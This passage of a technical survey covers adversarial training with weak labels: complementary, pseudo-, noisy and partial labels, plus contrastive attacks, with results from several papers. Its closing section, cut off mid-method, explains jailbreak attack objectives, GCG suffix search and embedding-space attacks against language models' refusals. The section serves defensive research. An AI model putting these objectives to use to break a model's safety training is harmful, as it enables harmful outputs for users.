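On Kuzushiji, training starts with 10 epochs without attacks. The radius ε then grows over E_s = 50 epochs to its full value of 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. It is 0.029 after 10 of these epochs and 0.15 after 25. The number of attack steps stays at 40, and the step size grows in proportion to the radius. On CIFAR-10, training consists of 40 epochs without attacks, 40 with a growing radius and 40 at the full radius of 8/255.

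The second part, the pseudo-label attack, gradually replaces the complementary label with the model's own guess, ŷ:

−(K − 1) log( γ Σ_{j≠ȳ} p_j + (1 − γ) p_ŷ )

To choose ŷ, the algorithm keeps a running average of the model's predictions on the unaltered image, with 90% of the weight on the old average and 10% on the new prediction. It then takes the most probable class other than ȳ. The weight γ falls linearly from 1 to 0. At γ = 1, the loss is LOG. At γ = 0 with ten classes, it is nine times the cross-entropy for the guessed class.

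If the guess is cat, the loss changes the attacker's preferences in the earlier example as follows, with the factor K − 1 omitted.

| γ | Original image | Truck raised to 0.40 | Dog raised to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.511 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.431 | 0.693 | 0.598 |
| 0 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 1.609 |

Once γ falls below 0.4, the attack selects the perturbation that makes the model predict dog, which is a definite error. But this works only if the guessed label ŷ is correct. If ŷ is dog, the attack lowers the dog probability and may raise the true class's probability, and the update then trains the model to predict the wrong label.

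The accuracy of the pseudo-labels depends on the radius schedule. In one test on Kuzushiji, attacks with a growing radius began in the first epoch. The table shows the pseudo-label accuracy when the radius took 50 or 10 epochs to reach 0.3.

| Epoch | Slow schedule: radius | Slow: guesses correct | Fast schedule: radius | Fast: guesses correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 12.52% | 0.0073 | 11.08% |
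| 3 | 0.0027 | 46.78% | 0.0618 | 12.93% |
| 5 | 0.0073 | 71.81% | 0.1500 | 13.00% |
| 10 | 0.0286 | 90.39% | 0.3000 | 13.01% |

With the slow schedule, the guesses were 90% correct before the radius reached a tenth of its final value, while with the fast one they never got much better than chance. E_s also controls how quickly γ falls in the main experiments, so the fast schedule may have introduced bad guesses too early. But the radius is the more likely cause, because the two schedules' results already differed by the second epoch, when γ would have been at least 0.8 in both.

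Zhou and colleagues stop updating the running average when the radius passes half its final value, because strong attacks tend to reduce ordinary accuracy. They also report that switching γ abruptly from 1 to 0 makes training fail.

### Robustness without true labels

The natural alternative is a two-stage method. It trains a model for 50 epochs on complementary labels without attacks, uses that model to relabel the training set, and then trains a new model adversarially on the predicted labels. The table compares this method with the direct methods and the remedy under AutoAttack. Training and testing use the same attack radius, which is 0.3 for MNIST and Kuzushiji and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. NN is the backward-corrected loss with its negative parts set to zero.

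| Method | MNIST | Kuzushiji | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORWARD | 85.41% | 22.01% | 12.94% | 19.68% |
| SCL_NL | 75.98% | 20.86% | 12.79% | 19.67% |
| LOG | 84.88% | 18.78% | 10.44% | 19.68% |
| SCL_EXP | 10.47% | 8.21% | 12.38% | 19.68% |
| EXP | 10.99% | 10.00% | 10.37% | 19.65% |
| FREE | 22.68% | 4.08% | 10.32% | 19.68% |
| NN | 60.65% | 8.87% | 11.10% | 19.68% |
| Two-stage | 92.06% | 64.57% | 38.89% | 47.31% |
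| Warm-up and pseudo-labels | 92.37% | 68.75% | 40.28% | 47.47% |
| True labels | 92.53% | 70.63% | 43.47% | 47.05% |

No direct method exceeds 12.94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. On SVHN, the accuracy of all seven is close to the share of the most common digit in the test set, so the models have almost certainly learned to predict that digit for every image. The Kuzushiji averages for FORWARD, SCL_NL and LOG have standard deviations of 17 to 20 points because training collapsed in some runs but not others.

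The two-stage method, which never builds an attack from complementary labels, succeeds on every dataset. This is strong evidence that the labels contain enough information for robust training. The remedy improves on the two-stage method by 4.18 points on Kuzushiji and 1.39 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 gain is about three times the standard deviation of either method (0.46 and 0.39), though these deviations are computed from at most three runs. The gains of 0.31 points on MNIST and 0.16 on SVHN are too small to distinguish from chance.

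The comparison on Kuzushiji is somewhat uneven because the remedy gets more adversarial training than the two-stage method. According to the commands in Zhou and colleagues' published code, the remedy gets 90 epochs, counting those with a growing radius, and the two-stage method gets 50. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 80 and 70, so the smaller gain there is the better estimate of what the remedy itself contributes.

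Training without true labels lowers accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images more than it lowers robustness. The remedy reaches 65.88% on unaltered images, compared with 78.10% for training on true labels, but trails by only 3.19 points under AutoAttack. However, the true-label model is a weak baseline. Its 43.47% under AutoAttack is below the 48.75% that Sriramanan and colleagues reported for a TRADES model with the same architecture, so a better-tuned true-label model might have a larger lead.

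Another problem is that Zhou and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD on the test images. This uses the test set's true labels, which someone with only complementary labels would not have, and it hides any robust overfitting. The backward-corrected loss can be used to validate models without true labels, because it matches the ordinary loss on average, even when it is a poor loss to train on. Ishida and colleagues used it this way for ordinary training. Nobody appears to have tested whether it works for choosing a robust checkpoint, and its average no longer equals the ordinary adversarial loss if the attack uses the single complementary label.

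On SVHN, both the remedy and the two-stage method slightly outperform training with true labels. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a small share of wrong pseudo-labels can help adversarial training.

### Which part of the remedy matters

Zhou and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Kuzushiji. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Loss | Alone | With warm-up | With pseudo-labels | With both |
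|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOG | 18.78% | 62.23% | 39.65% | 68.75% |
| SCL_NL | 20.86% | 62.27% | 21.58% | 67.87% |
| SCL_EXP | 8.21% | 61.17% | 10.00% | 66.36% |
| EXP | 10.00% | 60.90% | 10.00% | 65.04% |
| FORWARD | 22.01% | 61.66% | – | – |
| NN | 8.87% | 59.84% | – | – |
| FREE | 4.08% | 57.39% | – | – |

Most of the improvement comes from the warm-up, which adds 43.45 points for LOG even though the attack still targets a randomly chosen wrong class. Pseudo-labels alone raise the average to 39.65%, but with a standard deviation of 21 points, and they don't improve results for the exponential losses. Adding them to the warm-up contributes another 6.52 points for LOG.

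The warm-up column is also the best available test of the shared attack direction. Once training is stable, the five losses that depend only on p_ȳ are within 1.4 points of one another. Much of that range could be chance, since FORWARD and SCL_NL have identical gradients and still differ by 0.61 points. FREE and NN, which produce different attacks, do worse than all five, but their updates also differ, so the attacks may not be the cause.

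On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the warm-up brings little improvement without pseudo-labels, while pseudo-labels do quite well without the warm-up. Zhou and colleagues attribute the instability on Kuzushiji to the small network they used for it, and the weak effect of the warm-up on CIFAR-10 to its harder images.

The algorithm uses the same changing loss to generate attacks and to update the parameters, so the gain from pseudo-labels may not come from better attacks alone, despite the name "pseudo-label attack". By the end of the schedule, the model is learning from ordinary cross-entropy on guessed labels, which gives it a much clearer signal than LOG does. Training one model with pseudo-labels only in the attack and another with them only in the update would separate the two effects, but Zhou and colleagues did not run this comparison.

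When they varied the warm-up, increasing the number of attack steps along with the radius worked about as well as increasing the step size and needed less computation, but some runs became unstable. The results hardly changed over a wide range of schedule lengths.

### Several complementary labels

Some annotators could rule out more than one class. For a set S of complementary labels, LOG becomes

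−[(K − 1)/|S|] · log Σ_{j∉S} p_j

An attack on this loss raises the total probability of the classes in S. When S contains three of the nine wrong classes, the chance that it includes the runner-up is one in three, compared with one in nine for a single label. When S contains every wrong class, only the true class remains in the sum, the factor becomes 1, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

As this progression suggests, Zhou and colleagues found that direct training with LOG on Kuzushiji became more stable as they added complementary labels to each image, and its results eventually came close to those from training on true labels. This supports their view that having only one complementary label per image causes much of the trouble, though each added label improves the update as well as the attack.

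They also compared the methods on sets of several labels, drawn as in *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels*. All figures except those in the last column are accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Method | Kuzushiji | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP | 7.25% | 27.42% | 37.01% |
| LOG | 50.04% | 32.53% | 52.02% |
| Two-stage | 65.91% | 43.63% | 77.11% |
| Warm-up and pseudo-labels | 71.48% | 42.56% | 82.33% |
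| True labels | 70.63% | 43.47% | 78.10% |

On CIFAR-10, the direct methods now learn something, but the remedy is no longer more robust than the simpler two-stage method. It is 1.07 points less accurate under AutoAttack, although it is 5.22 points more accurate on unaltered images. The extra labels presumably make the first stage's predictions so good that refining them during the attack adds little.

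### Attacks that ignore the label

If a complementary label makes a poor attack, one alternative is the TRADES attack, which needs no label. On Kuzushiji, Zhou and colleagues combined this attack with three ways of updating the parameters: the TRADES loss with pseudo-labels, LOG, and their own mixture of summed probability and pseudo-label. Their full method produced more robust models than any of these combinations.

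This is some evidence that a label-free attack does not solve the problem, but the test was limited. Zhou and colleagues set the weight on robustness to 1 in the version with the TRADES loss, although larger weights had made Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models more robust. Zhou and colleagues suggest that complementary labels may need a form of TRADES designed for them.

### More classes and less convenient labels

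With 100 classes, a uniformly chosen complementary label rules out one of the 99 wrong classes, and an attack aimed at that class targets the wrong class the model scores highest only about 1% of the time. According to the notes to Zhou and colleagues' code, learning from single complementary labels fails on CIFAR-100, so their remedy lacks the reasonable initial predictions it builds on.

Later research, which does not involve attacks, has made progress on this problem. Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, argue that drawing complementary labels uniformly is the obstacle. They instead draw the labels from a limited subset of the classes, and report more than seven times the accuracy of traditional methods on CIFAR-100 and on a 200-class set of small images.

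Biased labels would affect both the attack and the learning. If the labels often named classes that people confuse with the true one, such as "not a dog" for a cat, a summed-probability attack would more often target a class that a small perturbation can reach. If they came from a few unrelated classes, the attack would rarely test the boundaries where the model is most likely to err. Collecting labels that name easily confused classes takes some care, because workers may prefer to name an obviously wrong class. Ishida and colleagues mention paying more for difficult labels as a remedy.

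Real annotators may not follow the uniform assumption. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (Wang, Ishida et al., 2023) replaces it with a different assumption about how the labels arise and splits the task into one two-class problem per class. In the problem for dogs, for example, images labelled "not a dog" are known negatives and the rest are unlabelled. An attack could then raise or lower each class's score separately instead of through a softmax, but the method was designed for training without attacks.

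Zhou and colleagues' 2022 paper seems to have little direct follow-up. A university record lists eight Scopus citations for it. The closest later papers study other kinds of incomplete labels. *Robust Partial-Label Learning by Leveraging Class Activation Values* (2025) uses sets of candidate classes that include the true one. A single complementary label is an extreme case of such a set, leaving K − 1 classes open. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) combines labelled and unlabelled images.

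## Attacks with noisy, partial or missing labels

Some training images have only a complementary label, which names a class the image does not belong to. Others have no label, a label that may be wrong, or a short list of classes that includes the right one. In all these cases the attacker needs a substitute for the true class, and a bad substitute can produce a perturbation that does not mislead the model.

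### Attacking the model's own prediction

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) bounds the robust error by two terms similar to those behind TRADES. One is the ordinary error, and the other is a smoothness term that measures how often an attack can change the prediction. Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model classifies 87% of unaltered images correctly and 46% of attacked ones. Its robust error is therefore 54%, of which 13 points come from ordinary errors and 41 from changed predictions. The smoothness term compares two outputs of the same model, so training can reduce it on unlabeled images.

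Virtual adversarial training, or VAT, applied this idea to ordinary semi-supervised learning before TRADES existed. Its attack maximises the same KL divergence as the TRADES attack, but where TRADES adds noise to escape the zero gradient at the original image, VAT uses the curvature. For a small perturbation,

KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at δ = 0. Within an ℓ2 ball, the best direction is the leading eigenvector of H. Power iteration approximates it by starting from a random vector d and repeatedly replacing d with Hd, scaled to unit length. The gradient a small distance ξ along d is about ξHd, so each round needs only one gradient. A single round is enough when the goal is ordinary accuracy.

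VAT's approximation has the same value at δ and −δ, so the perturbation can just as easily raise the model's confidence in its prediction as lower it.

Uesato and colleagues' online-target version of unsupervised adversarial training uses the same divergence as its training loss but takes ten attack steps. With the largest sets of unlabelled images, it was more robust than a one-step version of VAT by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on SVHN.

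Its attack maximises the margin against the class that the model currently predicts for the original image, instead of maximising the divergence. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the divergence causes trouble when a random start raises the probability of the predicted class, because the gradient then raises it further. They report that using the predicted class as a hard label worked better, but give no figures.

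The target also has to stay fixed during the parameter update. When gradients flowed through the prediction on the original image, and the unlabelled images had no other target, the model learned to give every class the same probability on them. Its predictions on the original and adversarial images then agreed perfectly but were useless for classification.

### Attacking a fixed pseudo-label

The fixed-target version works like the two-stage method for complementary labels, except that its first classifier learns from the correctly labelled images and assigns pseudo-labels only to the unlabelled ones. A third version, UAT++, adds the divergence to the training loss. To save computation, it reuses the perturbation made from the pseudo-label, so its attack is the same as the fixed-target version's.

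Uesato and colleagues tested UAT++ by removing most of the labels from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They used 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10, and 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images from SVHN. The table gives accuracy under a 20-step attack, at a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for SVHN.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled set only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
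| Labelled and unlabelled sets | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| Both sets with true labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

Removing the labels from almost 90% of the CIFAR-10 images lowered robust accuracy by only 1.4 points. Robust accuracy was 51.9% with 2,000 labels and 47.7% with 1,000. The online-target version reached about 45% with 4,000 labels, well below the fixed-target version, but the two also differ in their training loss, so the attack may not be the reason for the gap.

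A second experiment shows why the test matters. It used all the CIFAR-10 labels and up to 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 comes from.

| Model | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues' model | 47.04% | 44.54% | 2.50 |
| Adversarial training, reimplemented | 52.93% | 47.10% | 5.83 |
| TRADES | 57.11% | 52.58% | 4.53 |
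| UAT++, 200,000 extra images | 62.18% | 53.35% | 8.83 |

With the same architecture, UAT++ leads TRADES by 5.07 points in the weaker test and by 0.77 in the stronger one. Uesato and colleagues trained both UAT++ and the reimplementation with margin-loss attacks. The large drops fit Gowal and colleagues' later finding that margin attacks during training inflate the results of weaker tests. Uesato and colleagues found no gradient masking when they tested for it with a gradient-free attack, but that attack was also weaker than MultiTargeted. A much deeper UAT++ network reached 56.30% under MultiTargeted.

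### Robust self-training

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a nearly identical method, robust self-training, at the same time. It also gets its pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier, but it then trains with the TRADES loss. This loss uses the pseudo-label only in the cross-entropy on the unaltered image, while the attack maximises the divergence from the model's own prediction on that image. A wrong pseudo-label therefore cannot misdirect the attack directly, although it can still teach the model a wrong prediction.

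On CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images, robust self-training reached 62.5% accuracy under a tuned 40-step attack with five restarts, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES model. The same architecture reached 54.1% when trained with early stopping and without the extra images. AutoAttack later lowered the figure for robust self-training to 59.53%. Self-training without attacks during training gave 96.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% on attacked ones.

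Carmon and colleagues also adapted VAT to this setting, keeping the ten-step divergence attack. The best version differs from robust self-training only in omitting the cross-entropy on pseudo-labels. It reached 56.5%, six points less than robust self-training. Both methods use the same attack loss, so the gap comes from what the model learns about the unlabelled images. Carmon and colleagues suggest that pseudo-labels from an accurate ordinary classifier give a better signal than the predictions of a robust model, which never becomes as accurate on unaltered images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives a similar explanation, describing robust self-training as a way to mimic the ordinary classifier on more inputs while also optimising for robustness.

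Pseudo-labels worked almost as well as true labels on SVHN. At a radius of 4/255, training on 73,000 labelled images gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and using their true labels instead gave 86.4%.

### The quality and quantity of pseudo-labelled images

Pseudo-labels help little on images that show none of the classes. When Carmon and colleagues replaced their extra images with random ones from the same web collection, the gain in robustness almost disappeared. When 80% of the images were relevant, the results were close to those with their full selection, which contained some irrelevant images. A random subset of 100,000 images gave about half the gain of all 500,000.

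Gowal and colleagues tested quality and quantity with standard adversarial training on pseudo-labels. They trained another classifier to 95.86% ordinary accuracy and used it to select and label new sets of images.

| Extra images | Unaltered images | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000, original selection | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 200,000, new selection | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| 500,000, new selection | 90.68% | 59.12% |
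| 1,000,000, new selection | 91.00% | 58.89% |

The new selection improves on the original one of the same size by 0.71 points, almost three times the ±0.25 spread between runs. Changing the classifier affects both the images and their labels, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images adds 1.83 points, but the small drop at one million is within the spread. Each class contributes its highest-scoring images, so a larger set contains more doubtful ones.

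Uesato and colleagues reached the limit sooner, as their robust accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack fell from 53.35% with 200,000 images to 48.99% with 500,000. They had too few candidate images for some classes and repeated some to fill the gaps, so the two results do not contradict each other.

The share of extra images in each batch also matters. Gowal and colleagues gained 0.95 points by using 70% instead of 50%. Label smoothing, which should reduce the effect of wrong labels, brought no improvement.

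### When a wrong label misdirects the attack

Suppose a cat image is labeled "dog". A cross-entropy attack lowers the probability of dog, and if the model already predicts cat, the attack does this mostly by raising cat relative to dog. In the earlier four-class example, the gradient of this attack is (−1.25, −0.40). A sign step therefore lowers both pixel values and raises the probability of cat, which is the opposite of the step a margin attack would take with the correct label.

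A short calculation shows how general this is. If every logit responds to the input independently and equally strongly, a small step of the attack on a wrong label ỹ changes the log-probability of the true class y in proportion to

p_y + p_ỹ − Σ_j p_j²

The sum of squares is never larger than the highest probability, so the expression is positive whenever the model predicts either the true class or the wrong label. In both cases, the attack makes the true class more probable.

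The effect of a wrong label depends on what the model currently predicts. For an image of a cat labeled dog, if the model predicts cat, the image counts as an error from the start. The attack moves it deeper into the region that the model assigns to cats, so the search does not find nearby errors. If the model predicts dog, the attack tests whether a small change can alter that prediction. The update then teaches the model the wrong class for this image, but it still teaches the model to give the same answer across the permitted region.

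A pseudo-label misdirects the attack most when it disagrees with the prediction of the model being trained. Attacks on the current prediction avoid this disagreement because they use the model's prediction for the unaltered image as the label.

Uesato and colleagues measured how wrong pseudo-labels affect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the fixed-target version. They trained the labelling classifier on up to 20,000 images and used another 20,000 for adversarial training, 4,000 with true labels and 16,000 with pseudo-labels. Shrinking the classifier's training set raised its error rate from 7% to 48%. Robust accuracy hardly changed up to an error rate of 23%, and at 48% it was still 6.3 points above the best method that used only the labelled images. When they flipped labels at random instead, robust accuracy was nearly flat up to 20% and fell by less than ten points at 50%.

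Ordinary training on the same kind of pseudo-labels lost much more accuracy, 0.78 points for each extra point of label error. Uesato and colleagues conclude that the unlabelled images mainly improve the smoothness term, which depends little on the correct class.

Both 2019 papers support this with a model of two classes centred at μ and −μ with Gaussian noise. The classifier is the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its pseudo-label of +1 or −1. If a share e of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the signal in that average is (1 − 2e)μ, which is shorter than μ but points in the same direction. Adding unlabelled inputs averages out the noise. The proof by Carmon and colleagues requires 1 − 2e to be at least 1/6, which allows an error rate of up to about 42%. There is no such guarantee for a deep network, especially if the errors concentrate on particular pairs of classes.

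### Wrong labels in the attack and in the update

In the experiments with pseudo-labels, the same wrong label is used both to generate the attack and to compute the training loss. *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) separated these two uses on CIFAR-10. It replaced a random share of the correct labels with other classes and trained a ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD at 8/255.

When only the attack used wrong labels, accuracy on unaltered images rose steadily as the share of wrong labels grew from 0 to 50%, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell. Traces of the attack's search on a two-dimensional problem show that the perturbed points moved into the interior of their true class, which explains both changes. Zhang and colleagues compare the effect to replacing some of the attacked images with unaltered ones.

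Such images may be easier to classify than the originals. Some training methods deliberately create "inverse" adversarial examples by minimising the loss on the true label, then use the model's confident outputs on them as targets. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that these perturbations shift the model's attention from the object to the background. A wrong-label attack raises the probability of the true class only indirectly, so it may not have the same side effect.

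Using wrong labels only in the parameter update made robust overfitting milder, and the final model became more robust as the share of wrong labels rose to 30%. Larger shares destabilised training. Using the same wrong label for an image in both the attack and the update worked about as well, but mislabelling different images in each slightly reduced robustness.

NoiLIn uses the same wrong labels in the attack loss and the training loss, and draws new ones every epoch. For standard adversarial training, it starts with 5% wrong labels. Whenever robust accuracy on validation images declines, NoiLIn multiplies that share by 1.1, up to 60%. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the best and last checkpoints.

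| Network and method | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 48.09% | 43.30% |
| ResNet-18, label smoothing on the same schedule | 48.68% | 45.23% |
| ResNet-18, NoiLIn | 48.74% | 47.93% |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 51.06% | 45.29% |
| Wide ResNet, NoiLIn | 52.50% | 50.62% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 52.54% | 47.95% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES with NoiLIn | 53.14% | 50.16% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES and AWP | 55.88% | 54.91% |
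| Wide ResNet, TRADES and AWP with NoiLIn | 56.12% | 55.89% |

NoiLIn helps most at the last checkpoint, where it adds 5.33 points to standard training on the larger network, compared with 1.44 at the best checkpoint. With AWP, which already prevents most robust overfitting, NoiLIn adds only 0.24 points at the best checkpoint, but accuracy on unaltered images rises from 84.48% to 86.69%.

Comparing NoiLIn with label smoothing is informative because the two methods have the same average training loss on a given set of perturbed images. Smoothing gives each image a fixed mixture of labels, while NoiLIn gives it a single label that changes from time to time. Zhang and colleagues argue that these changes keep the model from fitting each image too closely, but they acknowledge that this explanation is intuitive and unproven.

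NoiLIn's result with Carmon and colleagues' unlabelled images is weak evidence for injecting wrong labels. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.53% to 59.91%, but the new run also filled 70% of each batch with those images, where the original had used 50%. Gowal and colleagues gained more from that change alone.

Adversarial training may introduce label noise even when the annotations are perfect, because a perturbed image normally keeps the label of its original. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) examines this practice as part of its explanation of robust overfitting. Memorisation is another suspected cause of robust overfitting. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong et al., 2021) shows that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise adversarial examples with completely random labels, although some training methods fail to converge on them. The same paper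 offers a remedy that penalises overconfident predictions. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, standard training with this remedy reached 50.32% at the last checkpoint of the larger network, almost as much as NoiLIn.

Changing the attack loss to one that tolerates label noise would not help. The mean absolute error, 2(1 − p_ỹ), is a standard choice in ordinary training. Like cross-entropy, it is a decreasing function of p_ỹ alone, so PGD with sign steps would produce the same misdirected perturbation. Such a loss can make a difference only in the parameter update.

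### Attack steps as a sign of mislabelling

The attack can help find wrong labels in a noisy dataset. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, count the PGD steps needed before the model's prediction differs from the given label. A cat mislabelled "dog" usually lies among correctly labelled cats. If the model predicts "cat" for it, the count is zero. If the model has only just learned the wrong label, one step may be enough.

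The count works because adversarial training makes isolated wrong labels hard to memorise. An ordinary network can learn to predict "dog" in a small region around an image mislabelled as a dog. Adversarial training also fits perturbed versions of the surrounding images, and their correct labels remove that region.

Zhu and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with 20% and 40% of the labels flipped at random. By epoch 100, ordinary training fitted the wrong labels as well as the correct ones, while adversarial training fitted the wrong labels much less well. Accuracy on unaltered test images rose and then fell in ordinary training, but adversarial training largely avoided the decline. Its accuracy on MNIST was close to that with clean labels, though the wrong labels still lowered it somewhat on CIFAR-10.

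The number of steps needed to attack an image separates correct from incorrect labels about as well as the loss, the usual criterion, and sometimes better. But Zhu and colleagues found low counts for rare images with correct labels as well as for mislabelled ones, so discarding every image that is easy to attack would remove some of the most unusual examples. Geometry-aware training, by contrast, gives more weight to images that need few steps, which in a noisy dataset include many of the mislabelled ones.

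*Combining Adversaries with Antiadversaries in Training* proposes perturbing images with suspect labels in the direction opposite to an attack, which lowers the loss on the given label. A cat labelled "dog" would then look more like a dog to the model, and its wrong label would have less influence on the update. The method depends on identifying the mislabelled images, because the same perturbation makes a correctly labelled image too easy to classify.

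### A set of candidate classes

A partial label is a set S of classes that includes the true one. The natural loss is −log s, where s = Σ_{j∈S} p_j is the summed probability of the candidates. Its gradient is

∇(−log s) = Σ_{k∉S} Σ_{j∈S} p_k (p_j / s) ∇(z_k − z_j)

The attack raises the scores of classes outside the candidate set relative to those inside it. Among the candidates, it pushes hardest to lower the score of the one with the highest predicted probability, whether or not that is the true class. No term in the loss compares two candidates, so the loss does not reward the attacker for making the model confuse them.

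Suppose that the candidates for the cat image are cat and dog.

| | Cat | Dog | Frog | Deer | Partial-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Perturbation A | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Perturbation B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Perturbation A causes an error but leaves the loss unchanged. Perturbation B raises the loss, so the attacker chooses it, even though the model still predicts cat. This is a serious weakness when annotators list classes that are easy to confuse, since mistaking one of these classes for another is often the error that a small perturbation can cause.

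A loss above log(K − |S| + 1) guarantees an error, where K is the number of classes and |S| is the number of candidate labels. With ten classes and two candidates, the threshold is 2.20.

As with complementary labels, the attacker could instead use the model's own prediction as a pseudo-label. The attack could then find perturbations that make the model confuse one candidate label with another, if the model has learned to distinguish the candidates.

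*Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* includes experiments in which each image has several labels, each naming a class it does not belong to. Ruling out those classes leaves a set of candidates, so the experiments are also evidence about partial labels. On CIFAR-10, predicting the labels before adversarial training gave about eleven points higher accuracy under AutoAttack than using the summed probability directly.

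### Attacks without classes

An attacker can also do without classes altogether by using a contrastive loss. Contrastive learning trains an encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector, to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same image, such as two different crops. Let s_+ be the similarity between the vectors of the attacked image and its other version, and let s_i be its similarity to another image i in the batch. The loss is

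−log [ e^(s_+/τ) / ( e^(s_+/τ) + Σ_i e^(s_i/τ) ) ]

where τ is a positive constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. This is a cross-entropy in which every image in the batch acts as a class. With q_i as the softmax share of image i, the gradient is

(1/τ) Σ_i q_i ∇(s_i − s_+)

The attack moves the image's vector away from the vector of its other version and towards those of other images, with the most weight on images that are already similar. If the image most similar to a picture of a cat shows another cat, the attack mostly makes one cat resemble another, which need not cause a classification error.

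The encoder cannot name classes until someone trains a classifier on labelled images. If that classifier is a linear layer with a weight vector w_j for each class, and the encoder stays fixed, its robustness follows from how far an attack can move the encoder's output. When that distance is at most r, the attack can change the logit difference between classes j and y by at most

r · ‖w_j − w_y‖

An image is safe if its true class leads every other class by more than this amount. Contrastive attacks during training can help keep r small, but they do not ensure a large enough lead, which depends on how well the encoder separates the classes. Fine-tuning the whole network also changes the encoder, so the limit on r no longer holds. If the fine-tuning uses only unaltered images, nothing in its loss preserves the earlier robustness. If it uses attacks based on the true labels, the attack loss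 is ordinary cross-entropy again, and the contrastive stage serves as a starting point.

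## Attack objectives in adversarial training of language models

Adversarial training can also teach a language model to keep refusing harmful requests when someone manipulates the input to obtain an answer, which is known as a jailbreak. Each training example is then a harmful request x with two possible replies, a refusal y and a harmful reply ŷ. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities:

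log p(y | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

The refusal corresponds to the true class, and the harmful reply corresponds to a target class. The analogy with classification is imperfect because a request has many acceptable replies, so a model that refuses in different words from y has not made an error.

### The attacker's options

An attacker who can add a perturbation δ to the request has four main objectives to choose from:

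- raise the probability of the given harmful reply, by maximising log p(ŷ | x + δ);
- lower the probability of the refusal, by maximising −log p(y | x + δ);
- do both, for example by maximising log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y | x + δ);
- raise the training loss without naming any harmful reply.

An attack is targeted if it tries to make the model produce a specific harmful reply, and untargeted otherwise. If the training loss is the cross-entropy on the refusal, maximizing that loss is the same as minimizing the probability of the refusal.

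If each possible reply counts as a class, these objectives correspond to the attacks on image classifiers. Raising log p(ŷ) is a targeted cross-entropy attack, and lowering log p(y) is an untargeted one. The difference log p(ŷ) − log p(y) is a targeted margin.

### Why lowering the refusal is a loose aim

As with a classifier, the second objective pushes towards each alternative to y with a weight equal to its current probability. Here the alternatives are all the other texts the model could write, and a model with some safety training gives most of its probability to other refusals. Suppose the probabilities after a harmful request are as follows.

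| | The refusal y | Other refusals | Other harmless text | Harmful replies | −log p(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.20 |
| Perturbation A | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Perturbation B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.30 |

An attacker who lowers the probability of y chooses perturbation A over perturbation B because A has a higher attack loss. But A only changes the wording of the refusal, while B makes the model comply 60% of the time.

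Lowering the probability p(y) of a reply y is the same as raising the summed probability of all other texts. For an image classifier with a known true class, that sum contains only errors, but for a language model it consists mostly of acceptable text. A better objective would raise the summed probability of only the harmful replies, much as an attack on several complementary labels raises the total probability of the named classes. Nobody can list every harmful reply, so a targeted attack raises the probability of one. That probability is a lower bound on the sum over harmful replies, and the attack can miss a perturbation that leads to a different harmful reply.

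### Attacks on token embeddings

R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) trains against adversarial text. An attack called GCG searches for token sequences to append to a request, which is slow because text can't be changed in small steps along a gradient. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) instead perturbs the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. Each vector can move by an ℓ2 distance of 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. The perturbed vectors need not correspond to any real text.

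Their first method, CAT, takes ten gradient steps on a purely targeted attack loss and then updates the parameters with a different loss:

attack: max_δ log p(ŷ | x + δ)

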